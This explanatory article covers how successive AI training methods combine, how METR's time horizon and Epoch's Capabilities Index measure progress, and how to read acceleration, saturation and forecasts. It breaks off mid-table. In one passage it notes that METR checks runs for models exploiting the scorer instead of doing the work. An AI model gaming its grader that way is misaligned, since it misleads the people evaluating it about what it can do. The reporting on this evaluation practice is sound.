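# Successive AI training methods: how their gains add up, when they level off, and how to forecast them

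## What are the training methods, and how is their combined effect measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to improve the output. Since about 2018, developers have found several distinct ways to do this, and they have used each new method alongside the earlier ones. The gains from any single method may level off, but the combined result has kept rising on the broadest measures available, and has risen faster since 2024. Whether that can continue depends on how the methods work and on what the measures can detect.

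### The training methods

Pretraining comes first. The developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of a very large body of text. Most of a model's general knowledge, from grammar to programming languages, enters at this stage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the cost in early 2025 at tens of millions of dollars for a single leading model. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had little training beyond pretraining. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, it could hardly write a coherent paragraph.

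A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further to answer requests, using examples of requests with good responses and usually also people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This needs far less compute than pretraining but a good deal of human labour. OpenAI brought instruction tuning into its main models in 2022, and ChatGPT made it familiar at the end of that year.

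In reinforcement learning (RL) on automatically checked tasks, the model makes many attempts at a math or coding problem, a program checks the results, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was rewarded only for its final answers, yet it still developed long chains of working. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's RL phase cost only about $1 million. The method's main requirement is a quick, automatic check. A proof assistant can verify a mathematical proof automatically, but a robot arm may need several minutes for each attempt at loading a dishwasher, and video editing has no quick test of quality. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, date from September 2024, which Epoch AI treats as the start of the new trend.

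Inference scaling means that the developer or user applies more compute to each question without changing the model's weights, typically by letting the model write out longer reasoning before it answers. This extra compute is needed every time the model is used, whereas the developer does the large training computation only once. Longer reasoning had been possible for years, but models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from it before the improvement levelled off. RL made longer reasoning more useful, which is why the two methods reached frontier systems together.

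Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that more inference compute, heavier RL and the production of reasoning text all arrived within a few months of each other. A jump in the data around late 2024 is therefore evidence about their combined effect and is hard to attribute to any one of them.

### Three shapes on a chart

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications, rather than equal additions as on an ordinary axis, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A quantity that doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) curves steeply upward on an ordinary chart but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one.

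A power law connects two quantities so that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose a model's error rate falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. It makes 50% errors with 1 unit of compute, 40% with 10 units, 32% with 100 and 25.6% with 1,000. As a formula:

error = 50 × compute^(−0.097)

The proportional gain stays the same, but the gains in percentage points shrink (10, then 8, then 6.4), and each one takes ten times the compute of the one before. This is also a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

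The logistic curve is the usual formula for an S-curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the inflection point and k sets the steepness. If the ceiling is 100 and k is set so that the ratio of y to the remaining gap triples each year, the yearly values are 3.6, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 96.4. Growth is fastest around 50, half the ceiling, and then the yearly gains shrink. The first few values more than double each year, so the start of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth.

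Logistic curves have two uses in this subject that are easy to confuse. Some people use one to describe progress over time, which amounts to forecasting that progress will level off. Others use one to relate a model's ability to its score on a test, which involves no forecast. Both measures described below depend on this second use.

### Four meanings of saturation

People call a method or a test "saturated" when they may mean any of four things.

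If a developer trains for longer with the same recipe, meaning the same model, data and procedure, the results can approach a ceiling. A different recipe may have a higher ceiling.

Returns can diminish without reaching a ceiling. In the power-law example, every tenfold increase in compute brings the same proportional gain, but each gain takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before.

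Money or text can run out even if the curve is as favourable as ever. Nobody may be able to pay for the next tenfold increase, or developers may have already used all the suitable text.

A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, can no longer measure improvement once models answer nearly every question correctly. Scores can level off below 100% because some benchmarks contain faulty questions.

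A plateau in scores may call for a new recipe, a bigger budget, a new source of data or a harder test, so it matters to identify the cause correctly. The most common mistake is to conclude that a training method has reached its limit when the benchmark just has little room left for higher scores. Scores published by Epoch AI show how this happens. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, which left only eight percentage points for later models to gain. Progress on GSM8K would therefore look nearly flat from then on, just as it would if the training method had reached its limit. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a harder test that imitates an American mathematics competition, the same GPT-4 scored 1%, while GPT-5 scored 87% in August 2025. With a higher reasoning-effort setting GPT-5 scored 91%, so by then the Mock AIME also had little room left, and the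 more useful comparison was FrontierMath, a much harder collection on which the same version scored 27%.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposes a measure that still works when models score near the maximum on existing benchmarks. It expresses a model's ability as the time people take to do the tasks the model can complete.

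METR assembled automatically scorable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. It then hired skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they could, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples). In their statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks with about four human attempts at each. METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

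The models then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff launch six independent runs per task and check them for cases where a model exploited the scorer instead of doing the work. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline, separately for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

In this formula, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is the rate at which success falls with each doubling of task length. At p = 50% the odds are even, so both sides of the formula are zero. Solving for t gives 2^(α/β), the 50% time horizon.

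METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a time horizon of one hour, the curve then predicts success on 77% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 65% at half an hour, 35% at two hours and 23% at four hours. It passes 80% at about 12 minutes, so at this slope a model's 80% time horizon, which METR also publishes, is only about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

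The fit needs failures as well as successes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR places a model's ability between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, so the estimate has no upper bound when a model solves almost everything. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

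The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised. METR finds that AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian find that 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for them.

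### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, starts from scores that already exist. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. Few models have taken all of them, and the benchmarks differ enormously in difficulty, so averaging the percentages would be meaningless. Examiners met this problem long ago with students who had sat different papers, and their solution, item-response theory, estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

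score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α (different from METR's α) determines how sharply scores change around that point.

An invented example shows how a model that takes two benchmarks puts them on one scale. An easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, X is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 points below the hard test's, so the tests are 40 points apart. Model Y takes only the hard test, model Z takes only the easy test, and both score 50%. Y therefore ranks 40 points above Z, even though they have no test in common. Epoch's software does this for all models and benchmarks at once, searching for the values that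 best match the whole table of scores.

Slopes matter because the problems in some benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. Epoch compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A large increase in ARC-AGI score can therefore reflect a fairly modest gain in general capability.

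The formula depends only on the gap between C and D, so predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are reduced to match. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, and it would be wrong to call GPT-5 "15% more capable". The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, which also have no maximum.

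Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model with one number is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on a test that involved images.

### Why a percentage cannot show exponential growth

A percentage score can't exceed 100, so a score of 60% can't double, however much the underlying ability improves. A time horizon has no such limit and can keep doubling, from one hour to two to four, as long as METR can find tasks long enough to test it.

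The logistic curve from METR's method shows how the limit affects a trend. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles every year, and someone tests each year's model on a benchmark of only one-hour tasks, again with β at 0.6.

| Year | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 14% |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 23% |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 35% |
| 3 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 65% |
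| 5 | 4 hours | 77% |
| 6 | 8 hours | 86% |

The yearly gain in the score rises from 9 points to 15 and then falls back to 9. Someone looking only at the right-hand column would conclude that progress slowed after year 4, even though the time horizon doubled every year.

The ECI escapes the limit too, but it records the same kind of progress as equal steps instead of doublings. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons for models that appeared in both sets of data. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon fitted well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit):

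time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula uses an earlier scale, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. It gives a time horizon in minutes, about 4 for GPT-4 and about 180 (3 hours) for GPT-5, which doubles with every additional 0.19 of capability. An exponential trend in time horizon and a straight line in the ECI can therefore describe the same progress. Neither calculation uses the models' release dates, so neither shape is built into the method. But whether progress looks exponential depends on the unit, and the doublings appear when progress is measured in human working time.

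## What shape has the overall trend had so far?

Neither the time horizon nor the ECI changed much in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Both began to climb during 2024 and have kept climbing since, at well above their earlier average pace. Statistical tests support this speed-up. It is still unclear which curve the climb follows, and for the time horizon the answer depends considerably on which tasks METR chose.

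### The time horizon since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models on it (METR 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). Most of the figures below come from that release. Lee gave the figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 in April.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
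| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of roughly 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best read as "at least 16 hours".

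The growth was uneven. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon went through about half a doubling in 14 months. It then rose from 5 minutes to an hour in nine months, doubling every 80 days. In the nine months after that, it rose from one hour to more than five, doubling roughly every 113 days.

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, using only models that set a record when they came out. The slope gives a doubling time, which depends on the year the line starts.

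| Line starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the line from 2019 uses their old values in both columns.)

If the horizon had followed a single exponential since 2019, the doubling time would be about the same whichever year the line started. Instead, it gets shorter as the starting year gets later, which is what one would expect if growth had sped up. The shortest doubling time is the least reliable because it is based on only a handful of models and its line starts at the end of the slow stretch after GPT-4, which makes the climb look steeper. The usual figure in news reports, a doubling every four months, is close to the one for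 the line that starts in 2023.

Later data have changed the trend little. Dror Poleg's chart collection *Old/New* uses METR's results file, which covered 26 models by April 2026. The collection gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

### The ECI since GPT-4

The ECI has the same lull at the start. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, which took the record almost a year later, scores 126.5. The record then rose to 130.0 in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 142.7 in December 2024 (o1), 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5), 155.1 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5).

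Epoch AI draws two straight lines through these records. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and the line for other models, which ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year.

The summer of 2026 was a small test of the upper line. No model beat Claude Fable 5 in June, July or August, and by the end of August the line stood at 165 while the record was still 162.5, which could have looked like the start of a plateau. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. MindStudio, a software company, noted that it beat the previous high of 163, and Epoch AI's entry for the model gives 167. The line, fitted to data from before the release, had predicted that a record set that day would score 165.3, with a 90% range from 162 to 171.

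### Eight curves, judged by their forecasts

Random variation around a steady trend can produce a run of good releases that looks like acceleration. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI used four measures to try to distinguish real acceleration from this kind of variation.

Two of the four metrics were the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the OTIS Mock AIME, using the same kind of item-response model that underlies the ECI. The fourth was a similar index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

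Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. They appear here in Epoch's order, from slowest to fastest implied growth. The letter t is time in years, and the fit determines the values of the other letters.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | stays the same |
| Reasoning split | two independent lines | differs between reasoning models and the rest |
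| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one break | changes once at most, at a date the software picks |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | grows, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | grows by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | grows, faster for a larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | grows by a fixed percentage each year |
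| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite on a definite date |

Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so in that series the single line means that the horizon doubles at a steady rate, and the exponential means that the rate of doubling itself grows exponentially.

A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit past data more closely, so Epoch ranked the curves by how well they predicted models outside the data used to fit them. For the ECI, it began by fitting all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024. It compared each curve's predictions with the models released over the following months, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch had decided in advance that errors up to six months ahead would count most. It measured them by the root mean square (the square root of the average squared error),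 which gives more weight to one large miss than to several small ones.

Epoch also prepared each data set in four ways, because the choice of models can itself create a trend. For example, if companies start to release models more often, the data has more points in the same period, which can look like faster progress. To correct for this, one version interpolated a value for every day between releases. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

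The pair of independent lines fit the data best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, the single line fit best, with no sign of a break.

In Epoch's September figures for the ECI, the trend line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a jump worth about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the lower line is extended to June 2026, the gap grows to about 18 points. Roughly three quarters of that gap comes from faster yearly progress, and the rest comes from the initial jump.

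The description that did best benefits from hindsight. Epoch chose to give reasoning models a separate line after it knew how they had turned out. Nobody could have drawn that line in June 2024, because OpenAI had not released any reasoning models. The evidence for a speed-up is still strong, since the single line did worse on three of the four measures, but the test is less informative about whether anyone could have foreseen the speed-up.

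Fitting these eight formulas also gives little evidence about whether a slowdown is coming, because none of them is an S-curve. Only the piecewise line and the reasoning split could have shown slower progress, by giving the later models a flatter line, and both gave them a steeper one.

### Why the growth law remains open

Epoch found that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines on any single measure. To see how firm the ranking was, it dropped one model at a time (or, for the daily data, one block of days) and checked whether a different curve ranked first. It counted any curve that ranked first in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch describes this as a rough guide to which curves are close to the best and does not claim it is a formal test.

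The near-tie arose because most sensible curves give similar forecasts over six months, which is about as far ahead as so short a history allows us to forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ECI either rises by a steady 14 points a year or starts at that pace and gains an extra 2t² points after t years. After six months the two forecasts differ by half a point. The 90% range for a new record-holder spans about nine points, so no single release could distinguish between them. After three years they differ by 18 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

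Earlier work at METR had a similar limit. According to METR's results page, its original paper compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That rules out linear growth and, over those years, hyperbolic growth. But the comparison can't distinguish a steady exponential from one that steepened midway.

Even the estimated date of the break depends on the method. In an earlier analysis that allowed one change of pace at any date, Epoch AI placed the break in the ECI in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from about 8 points to about 15. In METR's series, it found growth 40% faster from October 2024. Since April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, either the estimate is a little early, which would be unsurprising with so few data points, or something besides reasoning models had already begun to help.

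### What the word "reasoning" covers

In Epoch AI's two-line description, "reasoning" covers RL, longer answers and more inference compute. Comparing a few pairs of models in its table gives a rough idea of how much the three contributed together.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it had built on V3, less than a month later. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model on the same day; the "Instruct" version scores 139.0 and the "Thinking" version 144.8. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the gain was only about one point, with wide margins of error. These differences are of the same order as the 4.7-point jump between Epoch's two lines. Because the models in each comparison share most of their pretraining, the jump is hard to explain by better pretraining alone. But the differences combine the effects of RL and longer answers,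 and they don't explain the steeper slope afterwards, when developers were scaling up everything at once.

The lack of a break in WeirdML V2 may help explain the speed-up on the other measures. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have focused little of their recent RL training on such conditions. If that is right, the speed-up came mainly in the areas developers targeted with RL. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, and only a large break would show up against so short a baseline.

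### Did progress speed up again in late 2025?

In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). That would be a second acceleration, after the one that came with reasoning models.

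The record across all companies does not clearly show a recent acceleration. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI rose at a rate of 18 points a year. Measured from GPT-5.2 Pro, two months later, the rate is 15, close to the long-run 14. GPT-5 Pro was about two points below the trend line, so the rate measured from it partly reflects a return to the trend, along with any real acceleration.

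Anthropic's models improved faster after September 2025. The company's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, about 13 points a year, and then to 162.5 by June 2026, about 22 points a year. Some of this speedup was catching up, since Anthropic was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and held the record by June 2026. The speedup also depends partly on one model, because the rate from September 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 was only 16 points a year.

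Mowshowitz concedes that one can argue from public models alone that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and including them puts the estimated speed-up at about 1.9 times. Outsiders cannot test those models on the public benchmarks, so for now the case for a second acceleration depends largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have examined.

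### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, fitting one flexible curve, known as a spline, to all 26 AI models in METR's data. METR's tasks fall into 79 families, and they tested the curve on families left out of the fit. Both versions of their method predicted success better than the straight-line formula on all 12 of their accuracy scores.

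The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line for very short tasks and for long ones, but it is nearly flat for tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes. A model therefore needs far less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

The new method changes the estimates most for six models from the GPT-4 era, which have METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. In METR's table, that range includes GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-4. For some of the six, the new estimate falls outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give almost the same estimates.

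This matters for the acceleration because the trend lines from 2023 and 2024 both start in the flat stretch. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. That gap is more than one doubling on the chart, but the two values represent almost the same level of difficulty on Nguyen and Fithian's curve. METR explains that revisions like this to the older models, together with higher estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

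The speed-up remains even if we ignore every model in the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose one-hour horizon is well above that stretch, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, implies a doubling about every 150 days, which is still faster than the 196-day average since 2019.

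Nguyen and Fithian's own results support the same conclusion. Their method gives each model a unitless ability score as well as a horizon. When they rescaled those scores and laid them over METR's chart, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996, and the scores were closer to METR's points than their own recalculated horizons were. They attribute this to the flat stretch being short and to each model's score drawing on its results across every task. METR's chart thus seems to be a good picture of how ability has grown, although its labels in minutes are misleading over part of the scale. They say they do not dispute the exponential growth.

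They warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take people up to 30 hours. If tasks of several days turn out to be barely harder than tasks of one day, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the models. If difficulty instead rises steeply over some range of task lengths, horizons will appear to plateau even while the models keep improving.

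### Too few long tasks

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a term in the fitting procedure that holds estimates back from extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, from the same month, estimates that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the table above predate the correction. In April Lee gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, compared with the January figure of 3.6 hours. When the horizon doubles every three to four months, a 20% cut amounts to about a month of progress, so the correction lowers the latest points slightly and changes the overall slope little.

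A shortage of long tasks has been a bigger problem. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The additions lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, though, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in the set, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted the staff were serious when they called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded from this that the burst of growth in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artifact.

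Repeated runs of the same task add less information than independent runs would. If METR's formula were right and each run were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task should end the same way about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did so 83% of the time. Because a model usually succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt, a sixth attempt adds little, and METR needs more tasks instead.

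With few tasks, a small improvement in a narrow skill can also change the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time. Most were machine-learning problems or cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI had said it was training its Codex models for such work. One or two more successes in that range would lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The post argues that METR's chart covers the skills that companies have the best commercial reasons to improve, but it does not accuse them of chasing the chart.

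In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In June, METR gave three values instead of one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider them robust. In early September, its results page still listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. From about spring 2026, then, we can use the time horizon to confirm that models have kept improving, but not to determine whether the pace has changed, so the ECI is the better guide for those months.

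Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, thinks the problem is the choice of 50%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that Mythos exhausts METR's tasks only by that lenient standard, and that requiring 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of room on the existing set. He is right that reliability is a separate question, and that a 50% horizon doesn't describe the other half of the attempts. But a stricter threshold would not fix the measurement, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026), a January paper on the limits of the measure, notes that a model that gets better at very long tasks can even end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, because the curve has to flatten to fit the new successes. The close similarity between METR's 50% and 80% trends is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

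### Mostly coding and mathematics

The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up are all weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both, and can use RL in them because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though horizons differ greatly between fields. But the measure works less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two efforts to extend it, one to questions about videos and one to a broad range of tasks from the labour market. In both, the time a person needed poorly predicted whether an AI model would succeed, so a horizon in hours means very little there.

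In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the graph means little even for software and objects that the tasks are contrived. A program scores them, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have consequences. He also considers the group of people who set the human times too small and too close to METR's own circle. METR had itself listed most of the differences between its tasks and real work, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. These objections mainly concern the level of the horizon, and would undermine the trend only if the gap between tidy and messy work had been widening.

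In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart, which tracks the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete, with data that OpenAI released on research tasks inside the company. He finds that the length of task models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly on OpenAI's tasks between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This is the most direct evidence so far against applying METR's trend to everyday research, though it covers one company and a few months. People also tend to hand over harder jobs as their tools improve. If OpenAI's staff did so, success on the tasks they chose would rise more slowly than the models' ability.

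METR's latest results fall between these positions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on the longer, more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. According to Newsroom America, which draws on MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. These results come from a single date, so they show where judgment lags but not how fast it is improving.

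## How can methods that each level off produce a smooth trend?

A series of training methods can produce steady exponential growth even if each one levels off. Each method has to multiply the gains from earlier ones, and new methods have to arrive at a fairly regular pace. A short calculation shows how this works and how soon growth fades when new methods stop arriving.

### Gains that multiply

Suppose that each new method eventually multiplies capability, measured for instance by the time horizon, by a fixed factor G and then brings nothing more. Its effect follows an S-curve as developers learn to use the method, scale it up and finally exhaust it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of capability is a constant plus a sum of S-curves:

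ln(capability) = constant + ln(G) × (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + …)

Each S rises from 0 to 1, so each method's factor rises from 1 (no effect) to G (full effect). If a new method arrives every T years, the sum in brackets grows by 1 every T years, and the average growth rate is ln(G)/T.

If each method multiplies capability by G = 8 and a new one arrives every T = 1.5 years, capability grows fourfold a year on average. Two methods arrive every three years and together multiply capability by 8 × 8 = 64, which equals 4 × 4 × 4. The natural logarithm of capability therefore rises by about 2.08 every 1.5 years, or 1.39 a year, which is the logarithm of 4.

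This example and the tables that build on it are original calculations that use illustrative values, not estimates. The fourfold yearly growth happens to be close to METR's trend since 2019, in which the time horizon grows 3.6-fold a year.

The formula can also fit faster growth. METR's line from 2023 rises 7-fold a year, and the example reaches that pace if methods arrive every 13 months instead of every 18, or if each one multiplies capability by about 18.5 instead of 8. This flexibility is a weakness, because anyone who chooses the number of methods, their sizes and their dates after seeing the curve can reproduce almost any rising trend. The model is testable only when there is independent evidence for a method and its date, as there is for the first reasoning models in September 2024.

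### How gradual the steps have to be

Whether the total looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart depends on how long each step takes compared with the gap between steps. If the steps are logistic curves, the nth one is:

Sₙ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − nT)/s))

Its inflection point is at time nT, and the scale s determines how gradual the step is. A step takes about 4.4 × s to go from 10% to 90% of its gain. In the table, G = 8 and T = 18 months, and only s varies.

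| Scale | Time from 10% to 90% | Slowest growth | Fastest growth | Furthest above the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = T/4 | 20 months | 3.3-fold a year | 4.9-fold a year | 5% |
| s = T/6 | 13 months | 2.1-fold a year | 8.3-fold a year | 18% |
| s = T/10 | 8 months | 1.2-fold a year | 32-fold a year | 46% |

In the first row, each step takes about as long as the gap between steps, so gains from the next method speed up as gains from the last one slow down. The logarithmic growth rate then stays within about 14% of its average. In the last row, each method delivers most of its gain well before the next one adds much, and the growth rate swings between 0.13 and 2.5 times its average. For steps that overlap heavily, the size of the swing is close to 2z/sinh(z), where z = 2π²s/T and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This shrinks very fast as s grows, so modest overlap removes most of the unevenness.

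The last column shows that even with the abrupt steps of the bottom row, capability never gets more than 46% above the trend line, which is about three months of progress at this pace. A deviation that size would fall well within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which reaches to more than twice the central estimate. A smooth-looking chart of time horizons is therefore weak evidence that the underlying progress is smooth, because fairly distinct steps would look much the same.

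### How soon growth fades without new methods

The next table shows what happens if one method turns out to be the last. It uses the gradual steps (s = T/4) and counts months from that method's inflection point. "Gain" is the total increase in capability since month 0.

| Month | Growth rate, methods keep arriving | Growth rate, no new method | Gain, methods keep arriving | Gain, no new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
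| 0 | 4.9-fold a year | 4.4-fold a year | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.3-fold a year | 1.8-fold a year | 2.8 | 2.3 |
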